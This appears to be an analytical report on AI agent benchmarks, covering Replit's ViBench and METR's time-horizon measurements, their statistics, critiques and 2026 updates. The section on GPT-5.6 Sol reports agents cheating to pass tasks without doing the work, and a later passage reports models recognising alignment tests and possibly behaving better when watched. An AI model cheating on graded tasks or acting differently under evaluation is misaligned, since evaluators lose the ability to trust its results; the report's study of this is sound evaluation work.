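ViBench's 99% is higher than the agreement between any two people in this study, possibly because ViBench's steps are more clear-cut or its evaluator is better at operating unfamiliar pages. The two figures come from different applications and different human graders, so they don't show which evaluator is more accurate.

ViBench scores vary more between builds of the same application than between gradings of the same build. The team had three models build six applications five times each, and separately graded one set of the applications five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's five new builds averaged 19.4%, while its regraded set averaged 37.6%. A customer who asks for the same application twice may therefore get a useful one only once.

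### How Replit combines its tests

Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to check changes to its agent before they reach customers. It does not rely on the benchmark alone. According to ZenML, it has seen updates that looked promising in controlled tests make things worse for real users. Like Anthropic, it compares its methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes that the others can cover.

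The second method is A/B testing, which Replit uses for most changes that affect the agent, including new prompts, tools and models. Replit looks at whether users continue, what the work costs, how satisfied they seem and whether they publish anything. The last measure is closer to what customers want than any benchmark score.

The results can be hard to interpret. If the agent starts to work for longer, it may be doing more of the job or repeating steps without making progress. If costs fall, the agent may have become more efficient or stopped doing something useful, such as testing its work. Someone has to examine the sessions to find out which, and Replit has far too many for its engineers to read.

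Replit's third method, a system called Telescope, sorts these sessions. It reconstructs each one from the user's messages, the agent's replies, tool calls and errors, and writes a short summary of what went wrong. It then converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and looks for clusters, each of which is a candidate fault. Telescope doesn't need predefined categories, so it can find problems that nobody had thought to test for.

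Agents then do much of the work of fixing the faults. They read the affected sessions, propose a cause, write a change, test it with ViBench and other data, and recommend releasing, revising or dropping it. Engineers choose which problems to address and decide what to release.

In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent's working environment failed to set up correctly. This problem had not shown up in the overall figures. An agent proposed a fix and added a test for the fault, then ran ViBench to check that the fix had not made ordinary work worse. Engineers released the fix the same day, and user satisfaction recovered.

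Replit used ViBench here only to check that nothing else had broken. The fault appeared in real sessions, and a benchmark that starts every trial in a clean, working environment would probably have missed it. This is also only one success, and Replit chose to describe it. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), which announces a talk by Replit's president Michele Catasta, says the system turned weeks of engineering into overnight gains. Figures on how many of the agents' proposals survive an A/B test would be better evidence.

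Replit uses ViBench so often to choose between changes that some will raise the score by suiting its applications or its evaluator, without helping customers. If the evaluator and the agent rely on similar models, they may also miss the same mistakes. A/B tests help catch both problems because customers don't follow the benchmark's test plans.

### The authors' interests

Georgian took part in Replit's funding round of about $250 million in August 2025. It led the next round, which raised $400 million in March 2026 and valued Replit at $9 billion. Vaezipoor writes that the work on ViBench strengthened Georgian's relationship with Replit and contributed to the second investment.

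Both firms benefit if people come to see building whole applications as the ability that matters. Replit would also benefit if model developers tuned their models to the kind of application its customers want. Vaezipoor hopes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will use ViBench to improve their models, and says that talks with Anthropic and Google are under way. If the companies use it this way, ViBench scores could rise faster than the models' ability to build other applications.

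These interests matter more for the choice of what to measure than for the ranking. ViBench is open source, so others can run it, and Vibe Code Bench independently supports the finding that open-weight models perform poorly. No independent source has yet confirmed the 99% agreement with human experts, which the scores depend on.

### Security, maintenance and changes of mind

ViBench's evaluator sees only what a user would see. If the Mafia application sent everyone's role to every player's browser and merely hid it on the page, the evaluator would pass it, but a player who knew how to inspect the page could read the roles. The same mistake in a booking system could expose customers' names and telephone numbers.

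Such mistakes matter because many of these applications are open to the public. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 8,695 vibe-coded web applications and found 984 of them (11.3%) in active deployment. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) tests whether agents write secure code, but its 105 tasks are in C and C++, which people rarely use for web applications. Vibe Code Bench doesn't cover security, code quality or visual design, which its team lists as limitations.

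ViBench measures maintainability only indirectly, through the Vibe-on-Vibe tasks. An agent should find it harder to add a feature if its own code is messy. But these tasks test only a single addition, and an application's owner may keep changing it for years. A model may also cope with messy code that a human developer taking over the application couldn't work with.

People also change their minds, and then the agent has to alter or remove what it built. *FlowCheck* (2026) includes a small study that tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable in four stages: building an application, adding a feature, reorganising it and changing an existing feature. One of the four applications was a task board with columns, which the systems later had to turn into a whiteboard with links between tasks. Before each build, the researchers wrote down what should happen, and they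 checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, at least one in every application and every system.

Even in that study, the researchers fixed the requests in advance and gave every system the same ones, whereas real customers react to what they see. In *VibeSWEBench*, Islam, Ali and colleagues argue that evaluations should include developers' feedback and the agent's recovery from its mistakes, and they designed their benchmark around both. In ViBench, the agent can't ask the customer what a requirement means, and the customer never sees a half-finished version, so they can't change the request in response.

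## METR's time horizon: task length as a measure of ability

A percentage score depends on how hard the benchmark is. SWE-bench Verified was useful for comparing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5, but it would have been far too hard for the models of 2019 and is too easy for the best models of 2026. METR instead measures an agent by the length of task it can finish, defined as the time a skilled person needs, so that very weak and very strong models can be compared on one scale.

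METR published the method in March 2025, and its chart of the results became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The current version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes about half the time.

### Tasks from one second to 30 hours

The original suite has 170 tasks from three sets. A program grades every task.

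Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. In one task, the test-taker picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password (credentials.txt). METR wrote SWAA because its shortest existing tasks took about a minute, and GPT-3 failed all of those. The question writers didn't test any model on the tasks until they had finished writing them, to avoid favouring or disfavouring the models.

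HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it has to write new graphics processor code to speed up a program that simulates financial trades, aiming for 30 times the original speed.

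RE-Bench supplies seven machine-learning research tasks, each of which METR counts as eight hours long. In one, the agent receives a language model whose internal representations of words have been shuffled, and must restore as much of the model's performance as it can.

### How METR timed people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application built for them, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt.

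The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average, which would make the measured task lengths about 25% longer.

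People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR ignored the failures when it calculated task lengths. It had some reason to do so, because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task they expected to pay more. But people who succeed at a hard task are likely to be faster than those who fail, so ignoring the failures makes the task look shorter than it is. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

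Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people, as if they were a model, and got only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons, so a model with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily overtaken the professionals.

METR had no usable human completion times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them. METR (2026) later used tasks with both estimated and measured times to check how reliable each was. About 80% of times from individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at four hours may easily take two hours or eight.

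### From pass rates to a horizon

In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times. METR then fitted a curve to the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble others in the suite. The curve predicts the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β, the steepness, describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of h to t matters, so doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor whether the task goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

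Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the curve works. On the original suite, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the exponent at 27 minutes must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which gives the steepness:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.405$$

With h and β known, the curve gives the chance of success at any other length. For a one-hour task it is

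$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.405 \times \log_2(289/60)}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.92}} \approx 0.71.$$

So Opus 4.5 should complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and, by the same calculation, about 43% of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of the length cuts its odds of success by about a third. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which makes β about 1.44 times as large but leaves the predictions unchanged.)

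Two models can have very different 50% horizons and still perform similarly on shorter tasks. On the same suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that reports METR's results. These figures imply a β of about 0.56 and a 66% chance of success on one-hour tasks. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer and its predicted success rate on one-hour tasks was only five percentage points higher. Most of the gain was on long tasks, with the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks rising from 26% for GPT-5 to 43% for Opus 4.5.

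### What a horizon of five hours means

A horizon of about five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates. Completing many short tasks does not give an agent a long horizon, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

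An agent with a five-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take people five hours, so one can't expect it to finish any given task of that length. Trying again helps less than one might hope, because much of the variation in success comes from differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

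The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% standard does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of this kind of AI. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that the 80% horizons look much less impressive. Kwa and colleagues had reported both, and found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207 for the 50% horizons.

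This is weaker evidence of growing reliability than it appears. Thomas Kwa, listing the method's limitations for METR (2026), explains that the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so results on hard tasks can affect the estimate for easy ones.

Kwa also says that some work isn't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The curve for Opus 4.5 reaches 98% at a task length of about 22 seconds, but it is unreliable at such high success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

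### Time Horizon 1.1 and the March correction

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It removed some faulty tasks, repaired others, and added 73 from HCAST, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, so the times for the longest tasks are still mostly estimates.

METR also replaced its own harness with Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute. This made little difference. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old harness and 270 with Inspect.

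The change of tasks mattered more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 1,268 minutes to 729.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalized steep curves, a common way to stop a statistical model from following chance variation too closely, and this made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through its results on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 50% horizons of recent models had therefore been too long, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. The 80% horizons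 had generally been too short.

The table shows how the estimates changed. The first two columns of horizons predate the correction. In the last column, the Claude Opus 4.6 figure is METR's, and the others are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), published a month after the correction.

| Model | Released | Original suite (uncorrected) | Time Horizon 1.1 (uncorrected) | Time Horizon 1.1 (corrected) |
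|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 11 h 59 min |

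The last figure is much less precise than it looks. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's more recent attempts to measure stronger models.

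### Why the doubling time depends on the years

METR summarises progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which was 207 days in the original paper, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. When METR announced Time Horizon 1.1, it gave several figures, all from before the March correction.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
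|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so the top right figure uses the old estimates for them.)

These figures are compatible, and doubling times of seven months and three months may come from the same data. A straight line averages growth over all the years it covers, so if growth has sped up, a line that starts later will be steeper. The new tasks made the later lines steeper still, because they lowered the estimates for the GPT-4 models and raised those for recent ones.

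The short doubling times are less reliable, however. They are based on few models, and the horizons of the newest models are the least certain. In the corrected figures, the best horizon rose from about 3 hours to about 12 in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, doubling every three months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be about eight months. At 66 hours, it would be about six weeks. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because METR tested both models on the same tasks, so any error in estimating the tasks' difficulty would shift both horizons in the same direction. Lee is still right that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be partly a statistical artefact.

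Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts much more than errors in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's model o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. The horizon has to double about eight times to reach a working month, or 167 hours, which takes 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. This is why Kwa regards the long-run trend as the main result and warns against caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

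Even a well-measured trend may not continue. In Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four different growth curves fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### How the choice of curve affects the horizons

METR's fitting method can lower a model's horizon when the model's results improve. In its note on the March correction, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

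This happens because the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A steep curve fits even a few such failures badly, so the fitted curve is shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the fitted curve can be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled in the same test, to more than two hours, so the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons partly reflects the shape of the curve.

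METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same curve steepness for all models.

The choice of tasks can matter as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks. Training on the public tasks could explain this, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a single horizon.

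### Two reanalyses from autumn 2026

METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so difficulty increases as much from 3 minutes to 30 as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks.

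Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a question's difficulty from which students get it right, and a student's ability from which questions they answer correctly. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared this with the time people had taken. They allowed the relationship to follow any smooth curve on which longer tasks are never easier on average.

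Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 4 minutes to 15 has therefore improved much less than METR's chart suggests. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, when horizons passed through this range. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same.

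Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. It may be that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for such short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which has little to do with how hard the task itself is.

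The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, although for most individual models the improvement could be due to chance. Nguyen and Fithian say they are not challenging the exponential trend. They also calculated an ability score for each model without using minutes, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

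Their finding suggests that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours, where the suite ends. If it flattened there too, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models.

A second reanalysis deals with the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even though some human attempts failed, few people tried each task and some lengths were estimated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November, carried these uncertainties through to the results. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons moved much more. Counting the failed human attempts as evidence about task length raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than other professionals, by as much as individual testers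 differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between models' horizons, which don't change.

An error in the task-length estimates can change the doubling time if it affects short and long tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using the length estimates that came with it. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The estimates for the easiest tasks were much too short, which made early models look weaker than they were and later progress look faster. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of this kind in METR's suite. If more skilled people worked on the harder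 tasks, the estimates for long tasks would be too short, and recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports. He has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

He says that AI wrote nearly all the code for the analysis, and nobody else appears to have checked it. But the result agrees with METR's own tests, in which random errors in the times also had little effect on the trend.

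Nobody knows whether the errors in human times make the strongest models' horizons too long or too short overall. Ignoring failed human attempts makes the horizons too short. Random errors make them too long, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks it lists as longest. METR's rough correction for random errors lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

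### Tidy tasks

The most important objections for interpreting the horizons concern the tasks. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample.

METR agrees with much of the first complaint, and Witkin takes his list of differences from METR's paper. In METR's tasks, the agent never has to work with or compete against anyone. It rarely has to ration a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

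To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as real-time coordination or a novel situation, and counted how many each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The tasks averaged 3.2 features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted.

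METR argues in its defence that performance improved just as quickly on the messier tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. This is good evidence that progress wasn't confined to the tidiest problems. But even the messiest tasks in the suite are tidier than writing a research paper or most of what an engineer does in a week, so the result can't show that agents improved at that kind of work too.

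### Tasks that a program grades

METR concedes that automatic grading flatters agents, as it found when maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

Kwa also says that developers can train their models on almost any task that a program can grade, and that they train extensively on such tasks. Models are therefore likely to do better on METR's tasks than on real work, unless METR can make its tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which he says is hard. If developers have trained on more and more program-graded tasks since 2024, horizons will have grown faster than ability at other work.

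### Testers who don't know the project

METR designed its tasks so that an outsider could do them without knowing a project's history. Most engineers work on code they already know, which makes them much faster. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, where the hired testers took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair, adding a missing folder so that a chart could be saved, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a tester 81 minutes.

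The success rates of the three models METR tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, fitted the testers' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If the ratio from those few issues applied more widely, 12 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knew the code between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. The ratio should be smaller for tasks that METR designed to need little background, but a company that compares a horizon with its own engineers' working hours will overestimate what the agent can take over.

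The comparison isn't perfect even for newcomers. Adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a tester an hour and a half. The models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. The testers often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble keeping track of a large codebase.

Witkin's complaint about the human sample is also fair when applied to the length of the horizons. Most of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa expects that the best engineers at AI companies would be faster still. But ErnestScribbler's analysis shows that a sample that is consistently too fast or too slow would barely change the doubling time.

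### Other kinds of work

METR has also applied the method to other fields, using existing benchmarks. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR takes the similar growth as support for its trend. Witkin argues in a reply to readers on Transformer that the other benchmarks have many of the same faults. He says their tasks are also unrealistic, their human times are often guesses, and AI companies tune their models for them. He is right that the agreement counts for less if all the benchmarks are wrong in the same way, though shared faults don't prove that the growth is an illusion. Records of how agents do on people's everyday work would be a better check than another benchmark.

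In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In work like this, a model might do well on many long tasks and badly on many short ones, so a single time horizon would be a poor description of its ability.

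## METR's measurements of longer tasks, cheating and judgement

By spring 2026, the best models failed most of their attempts on only a few tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, whose longest tasks take people about 30 hours.

### Five tasks at the top of the scale

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart. METR estimated the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

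Five tasks are too few to measure a success rate. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one will solve at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A model with an 80% chance will solve three or fewer about 26% of the time. METR runs each task six times, but an agent tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time.

On METR's scale those two models would be very far apart. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks of length t, its horizon according to the curve is

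$$h = t \times 2^{\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta}$$

With the steepness calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 (β ≈ 0.405), a model that solves 50% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. If it solves 60% of them, its horizon is 32 hours, and if it solves 80%, its horizon is about 170 hours.

The real calculation uses the whole suite, so one task matters somewhat less than that, but it still matters a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which he put at about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

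The shorter tasks can't make up for the missing long ones. A strong model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, and those results fit many curves that start near 100% and fall at different task lengths. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of Mythos Preview's interval, 55 hours, depends on the assumption that success keeps falling at the same rate beyond that length.

Mythos Preview's horizon could be shorter than the reported "at least 16 hours", since its interval starts at 8.5 hours. The whole interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview may well be much better than Opus 4.6, but comparing which tasks each model solved would test that better than comparing their horizons.

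METR estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks, and timing people on even longer ones would be expensive. Lee points out that METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If only half of the attempts succeeded, as in METR's original study, each usable measurement would cost about $16,000. Lee also notes that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

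Marcus thinks people exaggerated when they said Mythos Preview had broken the chart. He argues that the model reached the limit of the task suite only at the 50% success standard, and that there is plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%.

Marcus is right about the 80% success standard. Horizons at that standard are several times shorter, so the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than them, and METR can keep using them to track progress. At 95%, however, a few faulty tasks can spoil the result. The horizons are also much shorter. On a curve as steep as Opus 4.5's, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about six minutes. Both standards measure reliability on shorter work, so they don't help anyone find out whether an agent can do a job that takes a person a week.

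### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same trials. They differ because METR treated cheating differently in each. Cheating here means getting a passing grade without doing the work, by a route the task's designers did not intend.

| Attempts with cheating count as | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours |
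| Nothing (METR discards them) | about 71 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours |

METR checks for cheating before it publishes any horizon. METR says a full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious ones, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the grades. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

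The rule for counting cheating can change the measured horizon by a factor of about ten. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in two, failing in two and cheating in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 67% if cheating counts as success. With the same steepness as before, these rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 16 and 52 hours.

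Sol's longest horizon is at least 24 times its shortest. Part of the reason may be that the rule also changes the slope of the curve. If an agent cheats mainly on long tasks, counting the cheating as success removes many of the failures on those tasks, so the curve falls slowly and doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times as long as the longest tasks in the suite, and one of 71 hours is more than twice as long, so only the lowest figure falls within the range that METR can test.

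Nobody knows what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if all the attempts in which it cheated would otherwise have failed, and over 270 hours if they would all have succeeded. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, but this is a fair estimate only if Sol cheated as often on tasks it could have done honestly as on tasks it couldn't. Agents probably cheat more when they can't make progress honestly. In that case, most of the discarded attempts would have failed, and 71 hours is too high.

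Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule for somebody who wants to hand work to an agent, because an agent that cheats has not done the work. The resulting time horizon may understate what the model could do under better supervision. METR does not regard its figures for Sol as robust.

The choice of rule also changes the estimate of progress. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, the best horizon didn't grow between the two releases. If it is 71 hours, the doubling time was less than two months, and if it is over 270 hours, the doubling time was about a month.

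If reviewers overlook one case of cheating in a task's six runs, the success rate on that task rises by 17 percentage points. On the longest tasks, this can raise the estimated time horizon by hours.

A November 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, suggests that it would be difficult to measure a model's tendency to cheat separately and correct for it. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had agents explore 36 tests of ability and 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes a test of its honesty may behave better there than on an ordinary coding task.

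### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published measurements made with a new suite, TH2. They focused on abilities relevant to AI research and development because METR wants to know how much AI could speed up its own improvement.

The new suite has far longer tasks than the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks are meant to address the shortage of tasks that strong models fail, while the open-ended ones respond to the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy.

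Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of task they can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These two figures fit METR's earlier results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, 13 months before Astra came out. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would have grown to about 37 hours by Astra's release. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 gives about 46 hours. Both results are close to a 40-hour working week.

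METR's original paper gave a doubling time of 207 days, or nearly seven months. Both press accounts compare the new pace with a doubling time of about four months, which they attribute to METR's original chart, so the pace looks little changed. Four months is closer to METR's later estimates for models released since 2023. The new figure therefore suggests that growth is faster than over the whole period since 2019, but not that it has accelerated much further in the past year.

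In April 2026, Lee calculated that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would manage week-long tasks some time in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. If the result for Astra is right, models managed week-long tasks sooner than that trend implied.

If the working week is a 50% horizon, like the headline figures in METR's earlier work, "can finish" means that Astra completes about half the tasks of that length. If its success rate also falls as steeply with task length as Opus 4.5's did, it would complete about 72% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be under four hours.

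#### Lengths that nobody has measured

Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. If nobody has completed a task, its estimate can't be checked against an actual completion time, and METR's earlier estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Random errors partly cancel out, but a shared error in the lengths of the longest tasks would not. Suppose METR's estimates for all its week-long tasks are twice the true lengths. Astra's true horizon would then be 20 hours instead of 40. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours seven months earlier, so the doubling time would be about nine and a half months instead of four. If the estimates are half the true lengths, Astra's horizon would be 80 hours and the doubling time about two and a half months.

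A trend fitted to many models would move less than this two-model example. But the error would always affect the newest models most, because only they solve enough long tasks for their lengths to matter. The same thing happened with SWE-bench Verified, where poor estimates for the shortest tasks made progress look much too fast.

Difficulty may also rise more slowly with task length beyond 30 hours, a possibility that Nguyen and Fithian's results had already raised. A long task can consist of many moderately hard steps, each of which the agent can check before continuing. For example, someone rebuilding a large existing program can compare their work with a working version at every stage. Designing a new program offers no such check, so a bad decision may not come to light for a week.

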